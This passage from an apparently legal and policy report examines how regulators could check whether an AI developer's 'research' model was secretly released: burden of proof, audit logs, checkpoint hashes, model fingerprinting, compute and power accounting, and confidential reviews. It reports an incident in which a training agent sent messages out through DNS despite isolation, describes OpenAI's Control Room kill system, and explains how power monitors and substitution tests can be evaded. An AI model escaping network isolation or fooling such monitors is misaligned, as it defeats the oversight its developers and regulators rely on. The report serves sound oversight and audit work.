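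The courts have often put the burden of proof on whoever relies on an exception. In a 1987 case against Italy over a public works contract awarded without a competitive procedure, the Court of Justice required the party claiming exceptional circumstances to prove that they existed. The same rule is easy to apply to Article 2(6). If the Commission shows that a company has put a system into service, the company should have to prove that the system's only purpose was science.

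It is less clear who bears the burden of proof under Article 2(8), because to fine a company for breaching a provider's duties, the Commission must already show that the company released the model or put the system into service. That proof also ends the exemption, and without it the company doesn't need the exemption. Putting the burden on the company would mean requiring it to prove that it had done neither.

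*Aalborg Portland* (2004), a judgment about a cement cartel, offers a compromise. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission's evidence may be strong enough to require the company to explain it, and that if the company does not, the Commission may have proved its case. By the same reasoning, if access records showed 200 accounts in Dublin, the developer would have to explain what the account holders were doing.

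*AM & S* (1982) may be the best precedent for handling a claim to an exemption. In that case, a company withheld documents from the Commission as confidential advice from its lawyers. The Court held that the company had to give the Commission enough material to show that the documents qualified for protection, but did not have to reveal their contents. If the Commission was not satisfied, it could order disclosure, and the company could challenge the order in court. A developer could similarly support a research claim by providing dates, lists of users and network settings instead of model weights. The judgment concerned legal advice, so it is not binding in an exemption case.

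### How the Act treats another self-assessed exception

The Act lets providers decide for themselves whether a different exception, in Article 6(3), applies. Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, such as recruitment, but a system with one of those uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. A tool that only sorts job applications by date might qualify. The provider must document its assessment before release, register the system in a public EU database and give authorities the assessment on request. Under Article 80, an authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to escape the rules.

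In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration requirement. The European Union kept it in the July amendment, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system low-risk or list the countries where it is available. They still have to name the condition they rely on, and authorities can request the assessment that contains their full reasons. The classification rules for these systems were postponed and do not apply yet, so there is no record of how the arrangement works in practice.

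A developer that relies on Article 2(8) has none of these duties. Some of this difference is justified, because Article 6(3) applies to a finished system that people will use, while an AI laboratory may run hundreds of experiments for each system it releases. But this reason is much weaker for a large model that a whole company uses every day. Without a written claim, an investigator doesn't know which exemption the developer relied on, or when it last checked that the exemption still applied. Once the investigation begins, the developer can choose whichever exemption best fits the evidence.

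### Oversight under the convention

The Council of Europe's convention leaves investigations to the states that join it. Article 26 requires each state to have effective mechanisms for overseeing compliance. According to the convention's explanatory report, the oversight bodies need sufficient powers, expertise and resources, and enough independence from the government to act impartially. States can use existing bodies, such as data protection authorities. The convention does not list the powers these bodies must have, so it does not guarantee them a right to enter a laboratory or see a model.

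These bodies oversee compliance with the treaty's obligations, so they have the same problem as an authority under the AI Act. If a project is exempt research, the treaty gives them nothing to oversee. A state that wanted its oversight body to check claims to the exemption would have to give it that power in domestic law.

Each state that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years, and periodically after that. The reports cover what the state has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. States do not have to report how they apply the research exemption or how many developers rely on it. Their approaches to companies will also vary. In their declarations, Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose to take unspecified "other appropriate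 measures".

The Conference has no inspectors and cannot compel a state or a company to hand over evidence. It meets only if a majority of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks for a meeting. If states disagree about the treaty, the Conference can help them reach a settlement but cannot impose one.

The Conference could still make the exemption clearer by recommending interpretations of the convention's terms. A recommendation on "made available for use" would not be binding, but according to the explanatory report, states are expected to take it into account in good faith. National oversight bodies would then have a common test for whether a system had left the research stage. The Conference can't recommend anything until the convention is in force.

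### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a developer whether or not the developer has released a system. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony to anyone who may have relevant information. The recipient may be a cloud company, a customer or a former employee, and need not be a provider.

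In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Some of the incidents the companies have disclosed happened during internal tests or involved unreleased models. Under the AI Act, the companies might have argued that such work was exempt research, but the FTC's power to make these demands has no equivalent exemption.

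American courts have also largely settled that an agency may demand information to find out whether a law applies to a company. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer refused to hand over payroll records from some of its factories, saying that the labour law did not cover them. The Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of Labor could demand the records to decide whether it did. Under *Morton Salt* (1950), a court will normally enforce an agency's demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

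The FTC still needs a possible consumer protection violation before it can investigate. A company that uses a powerful model in-house without telling the public may not have deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to find some other unfair practice. If the company had told customers that no unreleased model could access their data, the FTC could demand records to check that claim. Its powers are therefore better suited to checking what a company has said about a model than to discovering a model nobody has mentioned.

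### Whistleblowers

All these powers depend on the regulator knowing where to look. When a model exists only on its developer's servers, the first specific information may come from an employee. For example, an employee who knows that a "research" model has been answering a partner's customer enquiries could give the regulator the reasonable grounds for suspicion it needs to open an investigation.

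From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive prohibits employers from retaliating and generally protects people who break a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was not retaliation.

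The directive also works better than the powers over providers when it is unclear whether the exemption applies. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true and concerned a breach within the directive's scope. An engineer who reports a suspected release should therefore keep that protection even if a court later decides that the model was exempt. Without this rule, employees could not safely contact the AI Office until they had settled a question on which specialist lawyers disagree.

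EU law is much less help to an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer can dismiss them under American law. California's Senate Bill 53, which also requires some reports from developers, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies whether or not the model has been released. A salesperson who learns that a partner has been using an unreleased model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations.

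## What evidence can show that a system has not been released?

A regulator with the power to demand records needs to ask for those covering every route by which the model could have reached someone, because a single release defeats the developer's claim. Even complete download records, for example, would not show whether a partner had a password to use the model.

The claim also has to be specific. A regulator could ask the developer to state that nobody outside the company used or received any checkpoint from a named training run between 1 June and 31 August, rather than just that "the new model" is unreleased. An inspector can compare each part of that statement with records, and the developer can't later excuse a release by saying that the file was slightly different.

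### Five routes and the records they leave

| Route | Records that should show it | How a release could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| The weights leave the premises | Export logs, permissions on stored checkpoints | Somebody carries out a drive, or shares the file inside a cloud service |
| Outsiders use the model remotely | Access lists and keys | Several people share one account or key |
| The model runs inside a product | Serving records | The log gives the product's name but not the checkpoint |
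| A partner gets access | Contracts and bills | Access is free, or the contract describes it as consulting |
| Staff use the model | Internal approvals, staff access lists | Staff start before the approval, or describe their work as testing |

Export logs record data leaving a company's network, and they are best at detecting large, fast transfers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a file of 2 terabytes. Copying it in an hour would produce an obvious spike in traffic. Copying it over 30 days would take less than 1 megabyte a second, which could easily go unnoticed at a large company. The file may not cross the company's network at all. If the developer and its partner rent storage from the same cloud provider, the developer can let the partner's account read the file where it is. An inspector should therefore ask for the history of permissions on the stored checkpoints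 as well as the export log.

Data can also leave by an unexpected route. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment sent questions to an outside chatbot through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. According to OpenAI's account, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and the company stopped the job about two and a half hours later. The agent sent messages, not weights, but a log that covered only file transfers would have missed them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that encrypt weights before any copy leaves the chip, which would make such leaks matter less.

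An access list names the accounts that may use a model. Each request from a customer's software includes a secret code called a key. One key may belong to a single tester or to a company that passes on requests from thousands of its own customers, so an inspector needs to know how much traffic each key carries. The list also has to cover the whole period. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI in July 2026, describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks, paused their access after the model failed in unexpected ways, and later restored limited access. An access list from the middle of the pause would have missed the staff who could use the model before and after it.

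Serving records show which model ran, when, and for which job or account. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including evaluations, data processing and sampling during training. OpenAI built it to stop dangerous jobs quickly, but it could also supply unusually complete serving records for the company's research. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks whether the job still has permission before it produces more output. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), this software refuses requests by default if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, so switching Control Room off does not free a job from its control.

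If OpenAI keeps a history of those permissions, an auditor could use it to list the research jobs that ran. The list would have gaps. In November, the default refusal covered all research on frontier models, but OpenAI was still extending it to other research. 凤凰网 also reports that customer services use a different architecture, so the research records could show no sign of release while a copy of the same weights was serving customers on the other system. An auditor would therefore need records from both systems.

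Product logs often record only a chatbot's name, so an inspector can't tell which model answered a request. A company can move the chatbot to a new model without renaming it, or send a few percent of requests to a candidate model to see how users react. A better log identifies the exact checkpoint that produced each answer. The inspector can then compare the log with the history of the settings that direct requests to each model, which engineers usually keep so they can undo mistakes.

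Contracts and invoices are good evidence that a system has been released, but their absence is poor evidence that it hasn't. EU law counts free access as supply, so a partner may be supplied with a system without ever receiving an invoice. A broadly worded research partnership agreement can also cover access to a model without mentioning it. The partner's records are a useful check because the developer doesn't control them. For example, if they show that the partner's security team approved a connection to the developer's servers in June, the developer should be able to explain what the connection was for.

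Staff use is different because the company has to decide to allow it, and large developers increasingly record those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires the model to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, staff may use the model only in an isolated environment. In internal deployment it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. If ordinary use by staff in the EU counts as putting a system into service, the date of the review before internal deployment may be the most important date in the file.

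The reviews should leave several documents. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Because different people hold these documents, rewriting all three would be harder than rewriting one. An inspector who received only the final approval could ask for the recommendation and the committee's papers, and check whether all three describe the same model and users.

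Still, an approval shows what the company permitted, which may differ from what its staff did. An engineer might share a checkpoint with colleagues a month early, or a team might describe daily use as extended testing to put off the review. Some models may also have fewer records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessment of systemic risk to models that the company has deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This documentation could fill part of the gap, because it would exist even for a model that the developer never released. But OpenAI says it is still working towards full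 safety cases, and a smaller developer may have no formal reviews at all.

### Checking a sample of the records

A large company may have tens of thousands of access grants (permissions for a person or program to use a model), too many for an inspector to examine individually. Auditors usually check a random sample instead.

Suppose that 1% of the grants on a list gave an outsider access that the developer didn't declare. If an inspector checks 300 grants chosen at random, the chance that none of them is undeclared is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The length of the list hardly matters as long as it is much longer than 300.

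The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises any undeclared grant they see. Some will look ordinary, such as an account in an employee's name that a partner uses. If the inspector recognises only half of the undeclared grants, the probability falls to about 78%. Calling the account holder or checking where the requests came from would catch more than reading the form that authorised the account.

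Sampling is also much better at finding a common problem than a rare one. If only one grant in 1,000 is undeclared, the inspector has to check about 3,000 to have the same 95% chance of finding one. If a list of 10,000 grants contains a single undeclared one, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and the inspector would have to check 9,500 to reach 95%. This is a problem because one outside recipient can be enough to end a stage exemption. A clean sample of 300 supports the claim that fewer than 1% of grants were undeclared, which is weaker than the developer's claim that there were none.

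Employees with ordinary accounts may make up most of the list, but their access grants are unlikely to reveal a release. Grants to contractors, subsidiaries, outside email addresses and program accounts are fewer and more suspicious, so an inspector can improve the chance of finding a release by checking all of those and sampling the rest. If the inspector chooses the sample without warning, after the developer hands over the list, the developer can't tidy up only the entries it expects the inspector to examine.

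A sample of 300 grants from the list cannot reveal undeclared grants that were left off it. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, and they usually handle it by sampling from other records and checking each item against the list. The inspector would take 300 requests at random from the serving records and check the list for the grant behind each one. If 1% of the requests came from accounts that are not on the list, the same arithmetic gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer would then have to hide the release in the serving records as well, which a different team or a cloud provider may hold.

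### Registering checkpoints

An inspector who finds a model on a partner's server can use a cryptographic hash to determine whether it is the one that the developer called unreleased. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. Two different files will practically never have the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from its hash.

A developer could register a checkpoint by calculating its hash and filing the hash with an auditor, who records the date. The hash is only a few dozen characters long, even for a checkpoint of several terabytes. If the auditor later obtains a suspicious file with the same hash, the file is the registered checkpoint and existed by the filing date. The developer can't claim that the partner trained it independently or that it was created after the inspection. A law could attach a waiting period to registration,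 but the filing is useful evidence without one.

A matching hash is strong evidence that a system has been released, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because any change to a file gives it a completely different hash. Retraining a model for an hour changes the hash, as does splitting its weights into files of a different size. So does converting the weights to a less precise format, which is common before release because it makes the model cheaper to run. A model on public sale will therefore often have a different hash from its registered research checkpoint, even when the two give nearly identical answers.

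More frequent registration would help. The developer could build a family tree of the model by filing a hash for every checkpoint it keeps, the hash of the checkpoint it came from, and a short description of the change. If the inspector found an unregistered file, the developer would have to show where it belonged in the tree, for example by repeating the conversion from a registered checkpoint and producing the same hash. Conversions can be fairly quick to repeat. Training takes longer, so auditors could repeat small parts of a run instead, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool such partial checks as an open research problem.

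A hash does not show that the developer registered the right file. A company could register an old or unimportant checkpoint and keep its best one off the register. To guard against this, an auditor could arrive unannounced, choose some servers, and have the weights running on them hashed. Without a zero-knowledge proof, which would establish facts about a file without revealing anything else, somebody with access to the weights has to calculate the hash, and the auditor has to be able to trust the result.

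Hashes can protect the other records too. If a developer files the hash of each day's access and serving logs with the auditor every evening, a June log altered in September will no longer match its hash. Filing the hashes takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about the logs' contents. It lets the auditor detect changes made after an investigation starts, but not entries that were false when they were made or events that the system never logged.

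### Comparing a public service with a known model

When a model runs behind an online service, an outsider can't calculate its hash but can compare its answers with those of a known model. Researchers have developed several such tests since 2024, mainly to catch resellers that advertise an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one. A regulator could use them to investigate whether a public product contains a model that its developer describes as unreleased.

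Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify a model by asking about facts it only just knows. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. Some questions fall between these extremes, and one model repeatedly gives the same answer to them while others often give a different one. The answer doesn't have to be right. A model that always gives the same wrong length for a minor river is easier to recognise than one that gives the correct length.

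The test has three steps:

1. The auditor asks the known model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, repeats each question under varied settings, and keeps only those that get a consistent answer.
2. The auditor asks the known model the remaining questions again to find out how often it disagrees with itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, this left 681 questions and a disagreement rate of 4.3%.
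3. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect service. If it disagrees with the stored answers significantly more often than the known model does, the test classifies it as different.

Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models. The test detected the difference in all 155 comparisons where the service was running a different model that was cheaper than the known one or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, or in 28 more with new questions in September 2026. They also tested 28 real services on six reseller platforms and flagged seven as inconsistent with the advertised model. Answers from one service advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored answers 47.9% of the time, while answers from another differed 4.3% of the time, just like the original's. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the September tests,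 cost about $0.67 per audit once the questions were ready.

In an exemption case, a developer is in trouble if its public service matches the unreleased model, whereas a reseller is in trouble if its service differs from the known one. The 155 correct detections therefore suggest that the test would seldom falsely show a match when a developer's product runs some other model. The clean results in the 16 and 28 self-comparisons suggest that it would seldom miss an unreleased model that answered every request. This second conclusion is less certain because there were few self-comparisons. Even if the test missed one in ten such models, 28 comparisons in a row could come out clean about 5% of the time.

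Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Twelve of the 155 comparisons were between models from the same company, but those were separate products. Two checkpoints from the same pre-training run have learned largely the same facts, so their answers near the edge of their knowledge should be much more alike. If the Commission is right that everything from one pre-training run is the same model, the inspector only has to show that the product comes from that run. But if each substantially changed version has its own release date, the inspector has to identify the version, and a match may not be enough to do that.

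A developer might also use the unreleased model for only a fraction of requests. The service as a whole would then look different from the unreleased model, so an auditor who simply compared the two would wrongly clear the service. The auditor can instead compare the service with the released model it is supposed to use, and look for signs that another model answers some requests. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions detected 95% of cases once the substitute model handled a large enough share of requests. That share ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

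*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for substitution in smaller fractions of requests. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it, and counts the answers that remain very surprising after adjusting for ordinary differences in settings. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer under typical user settings. The test caught none of those cases at 10% and only 7% when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. A developer quietly trying out its next version could be similarly hard to detect. The test also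 requires the released model's weights, so a regulator could use it on a closed model only with the developer's help.

An auditor needs a list of candidates to find out which model is answering. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same simple question many times, such as to pick a letter, number or colour, and record how often it gives each answer. These frequencies differ between models, and 250 requests were usually enough to distinguish the 16 models they tested. They also stored the frequencies as fingerprints and, in simulations where one model was substituted for another, could identify the substitute from a list. A developer could file such a fingerprint with the auditor alongside the hash of each important checkpoint. The hash would identify an exact copy, and the fingerprint might still identify the model after a conversion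 that changes the hash.

However, changed settings can defeat the fingerprint. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to a service's configuration made some models fail to match themselves. This would hurt an honest reseller but help a developer with something to hide, which could add instructions to make its unreleased model look like a different one. Factual questions seem more reliable. Fang and colleagues' test made no mistakes in 30 comparisons of a model with itself and 60 substitutions, across six sets of instructions and settings.

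All these tests need a trustworthy example of the known model. *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies models by which of several equivalent tools they choose, suggests using the vendor's official service as the reference for a closed model. An unreleased model has no official service, so the developer would have to supply the reference. Fang and colleagues assume that the suspect has no control over the reference, but in an exemption case the suspect is the developer, who would control both the reference and the product being tested. The developer could give the auditor the wrong checkpoint, making the public product appear to contain a different model. The auditor should therefore insist on a registered checkpoint and check its hash before querying the model.

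A developer that recognises the auditor's questions could also have its ordinary released model answer them. The auditor can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts to send new questions that look like normal requests. But the auditor needs a public service to test, and there is none if the developer has given its model only to one bank, to run on the bank's own servers.

### Accounting for the chips

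Logs and tests can miss a release that nobody recorded and no outsider can query. But running a model takes computing work, so an auditor can also try compute accounting, which compares the work a facility's chips performed with the work its operator declared. If the two totals agree, little work is left over for anything undeclared.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula for measuring how much work each customer of a cloud provider has done:

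Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40% performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The provider can take the number of chips and the active time from its allocation logs and billing records. The following example applies the formula to a developer that runs 10,000 of these chips continuously for 30 days and whose declared work accounts for 98% of the total operations. The hypothetical model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token, which is a word or part of a word.

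| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total work in 30 days | 10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 2.6 million seconds | About 10²⁵ operations |
| Unexplained work | 2% of the total | About 2 × 10²³ operations |
| Tokens that this could produce | Divided by 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token | About 10¹² tokens |
| Tokens per day | Divided by 30 days | About 3.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens |
| Users it could serve | Divided by 100,000 tokens per user per day | About 350,000 users |

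The gap of 2 × 10²³ operations a month is too small for a large training run. At that rate, a developer would need about four years to reach 10²⁵, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The accounting would be good evidence that the company didn't secretly train another frontier model in the facility that month. It couldn't rule out a small model, since a month's gap is twice the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a rough test for a general-purpose model.

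The unexplained 2% could support a large hidden release. At 5,000 tokens per user a day, which might suit someone who asks a chatbot a few questions, it could serve nearly 7 million people. A heavy user, perhaps with an agent working on their behalf, might consume 100,000 tokens a day. Chips often run less efficiently when they generate answers than when they train, but even at a quarter of the training efficiency, the unexplained work would serve more than 80,000 heavy users.

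A release to a single partner would be far smaller. If the partner had 1,000 heavy users, serving them would take about 0.006% of the facility's work, less than one of its 10,000 chips could supply. No realistic accounting is that precise, because the result depends on utilisation, which varies with the task and with how well engineers have tuned it. A developer that declared 38% utilisation when its chips had really achieved 40% could hide 5% of the work. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation for a given task among the problems researchers still have to solve.

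Even an exact total of the computation used to run a model wouldn't show who received its answers. Developers legitimately run unreleased models extensively to test them, generate training data and let staff use them. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of a model producing answers for the developer to score. The chips do the same work whether an answer goes to a researcher or a paying customer, so a developer could record a partner's requests as an evaluation and the recorded uses would still add up to the total.

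Physical measurements have the same limitation. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to record the current flowing to AI chips for 23.4 hours. A program that had learned the patterns of idle chips and of inference (running a model to get answers) then looked for any other pattern. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained hidden training, even when the operator used five different methods to disguise it. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, typically within 3 seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

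Those results are impressive for finding hidden training, but the monitor would not flag a hidden release, because it treats inference as permitted work and serving a model to outsiders is inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which applies a similar idea to a whole facility's electricity use, also looks for training where the operator has declared inference. In principle, an auditor could do the reverse and use a recording of training to check a developer's claim that a facility never serves a model to anybody. This would be difficult with reinforcement learning, which normally involves a lot of inference. The recording must also contain only the work the operator has declared. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor records the permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

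The developer might not use its own chips for the release. It could rent chips from one cloud provider, or from several so that none sees much of the work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers share information to stop customers from splitting up their work like this. If a partner has its own copy of the weights and its own hardware, even accurate accounts from the developer will show no trace of the release. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from unexplained work in known ones, and limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, whereas the unexplained 2% in the worked case is only 200 chips.

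For small releases, interviews may be more useful than electricity meters. Even a release too small to detect from electricity use needs someone at each company to set up the connection and fix it when it breaks. An inspector could ask the developer's engineers and the partner's engineers, separately, how the partner's system gets its answers. Baker and colleagues count interviews among the methods that need relatively little preparation, but warn that their value depends on how well the people involved can lie.

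## How can evidence be checked without exposing proprietary work?

The records that could show that a model was released are often stored alongside the developer's most valuable secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and training code and methods would help a rival build its own. Logs may contain customers' prompts and personal data, and a file about an unreleased model may reveal the launch plan.

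An auditor checking a stage exemption can ignore nearly all of this. The auditor needs to know which checkpoint the claim covers, which accounts could use it and when, who the account holders work for, where they are, and roughly what they used it for. The auditor can establish these facts without reading model weights, training code or customer prompts. Some of the facts are still sensitive, because a list of accounts could reveal a secret partnership. Checking a purpose exemption requires more disclosure, because the auditor has to read project documents to judge why the developer built the system.

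### What the law protects

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), treats information as a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unpublished training method should qualify easily, but a list of employees' accounts is more doubtful because it may be worth little to a rival.

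A company cannot withhold information from a regulator just because it is a trade secret. Article 1(2)(b) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive preserves EU and national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to authorities that need it for their work. The AI Act's investigative powers are rules of this kind. A secret shown to a regulator should also remain protected, because it still isn't generally known.

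In return, Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. Deletion causes a problem in exemption cases, because a claim that is true in June may no longer be true in July, and the authority will want to compare the two months. The authority could delete the June records but keep their cryptographic hash, so that if the developer has to produce them again, it can check that they haven't changed.

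The words "strictly necessary" also give developers their best legal argument. A developer could object that the Commission doesn't need a model's weights to find out who used the model, and this would often be true. That objection justifies narrowing the request, but the developer would still have to hand over the access records.

The Maltese lawyer Gauci (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that a company can often obstruct an authority just by claiming that something is confidential, and that the Act has no procedure for settling the dispute. The missing procedure is a real gap, but Article 78 gives companies no right to withhold anything. It lists effective inspections and audits, alongside trade secrets, among the interests that confidentiality has to serve.

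The Court of Justice has also limited secrecy as a ground for refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated assessment to the person concerned. According to Gauci, the Court held that trade secrecy does not justify refusal in every case, and that a supervisory authority or a court decides what the law protects. The judgment concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, so it doesn't settle the question under the AI Act. Still, a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality has a stronger claim to see a secret than a member of the public. Gauci proposes amending the Act to give a company 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

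Secrets can also belong to someone other than the developer. A bank that gives the European Commission its contract for an unreleased model may not want the developer to learn what it told its own board about the deal. The Commission's procedural rules balance a company's right to see the file against business secrecy, and provide for non-confidential versions of documents. Courts can go further by setting up a confidentiality ring, a small group of named people who may see the evidence.

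### Redacted records and visits to the developer

The simplest method is for the developer to black out whatever the auditor doesn't need. In an access list, for example, the developer can replace each name with a code, use the same code in every other record, and leave the employer, country and dates visible. The auditor can then follow one account through the access list, the serving records and the approvals.

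The developer chooses what to redact and could hide an outside partner's account, so the auditor should be able to pick some entries at random and see them in full. Hashing can guard against changes to the rest of the document. The developer hashes each line separately, with some random digits added, and files a single hash of all those hashes. It can later hide a line by handing over only that line's hash, and the auditor can still confirm that every visible line is the original.

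A reviewer who sees the full text can also judge whether the redactions are fair. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the report without the five redactions in the public version. METR assessed what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the public's interest outweighed the company's, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable overall, but judged that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. A regulator could ask an auditor for a similar opinion on a redacted access list, especially on whether any hidden entry would change the answer.

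If the developer won't let records leave the building, the auditor can read them there. The AI Act already requires something similar when police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of certain high-risk systems. Under Article 78(3), the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may see it. Weapons inspectors work under comparable restrictions, known as managed access.

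An auditor on site can also test the records. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. An auditor with similar access could open a new account on the unreleased model and check that the account appears in the log.

The main drawback is that an official who has only read a document on the developer's screen may struggle to prove in court what it said. The AI Office's inspectors are allowed to copy records, so they would give up a valuable power by agreeing only to look. A third party could instead hold a sealed copy that a judge could order opened, which would protect both sides.

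### Auditors who report only the answer

A regulator may not need to see the records if it trusts an independent auditor who has. The regulator writes the question, and the auditor examines everything relevant and gives the regulator only the answer. In the Dublin example, the question might be whether anyone other than the company's employees could use any checkpoint from the registered training run between 1 June and 31 August.

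The auditor should be allowed to answer "the records do not show" as well as "yes" or "no". Otherwise, if the logs for July are missing, an auditor who has found no outsider with access may feel pushed towards "no". The regulator also has to limit its follow-up questions, because it could reconstruct the customer list that the arrangement was supposed to protect by asking whether each of 50 banks had access.

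Even the existence of an audit can reveal confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because people could infer by elimination which models they do have. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers involved in an evaluation can see the model's answers, and new employees practise responding to awkward questions in mock interviews.

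An expert appointed by the Commission must follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78, while an auditor hired by the developer is probably bound mainly by contract. The choice of auditor also affects how much to trust the findings. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies have given it model access and tokens (credit for running models), which it uses in its other research. A reviewer in that position could lose this support by offending a company, even though the company pays no fee.

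### Reviews of unreleased models

Outside reviewers have already seen a good deal of non-public information about unreleased models. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also told METR how they used those models internally, which is close to what an exemption audit would need. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says METR prepared private reports for individual companies as well as the public report.

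When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release, it used the model through an API, so the weights stayed with OpenAI. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, and it received updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

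Anthropic had even more control over METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concerned a model already on sale. The company could redact sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication. It used neither power, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

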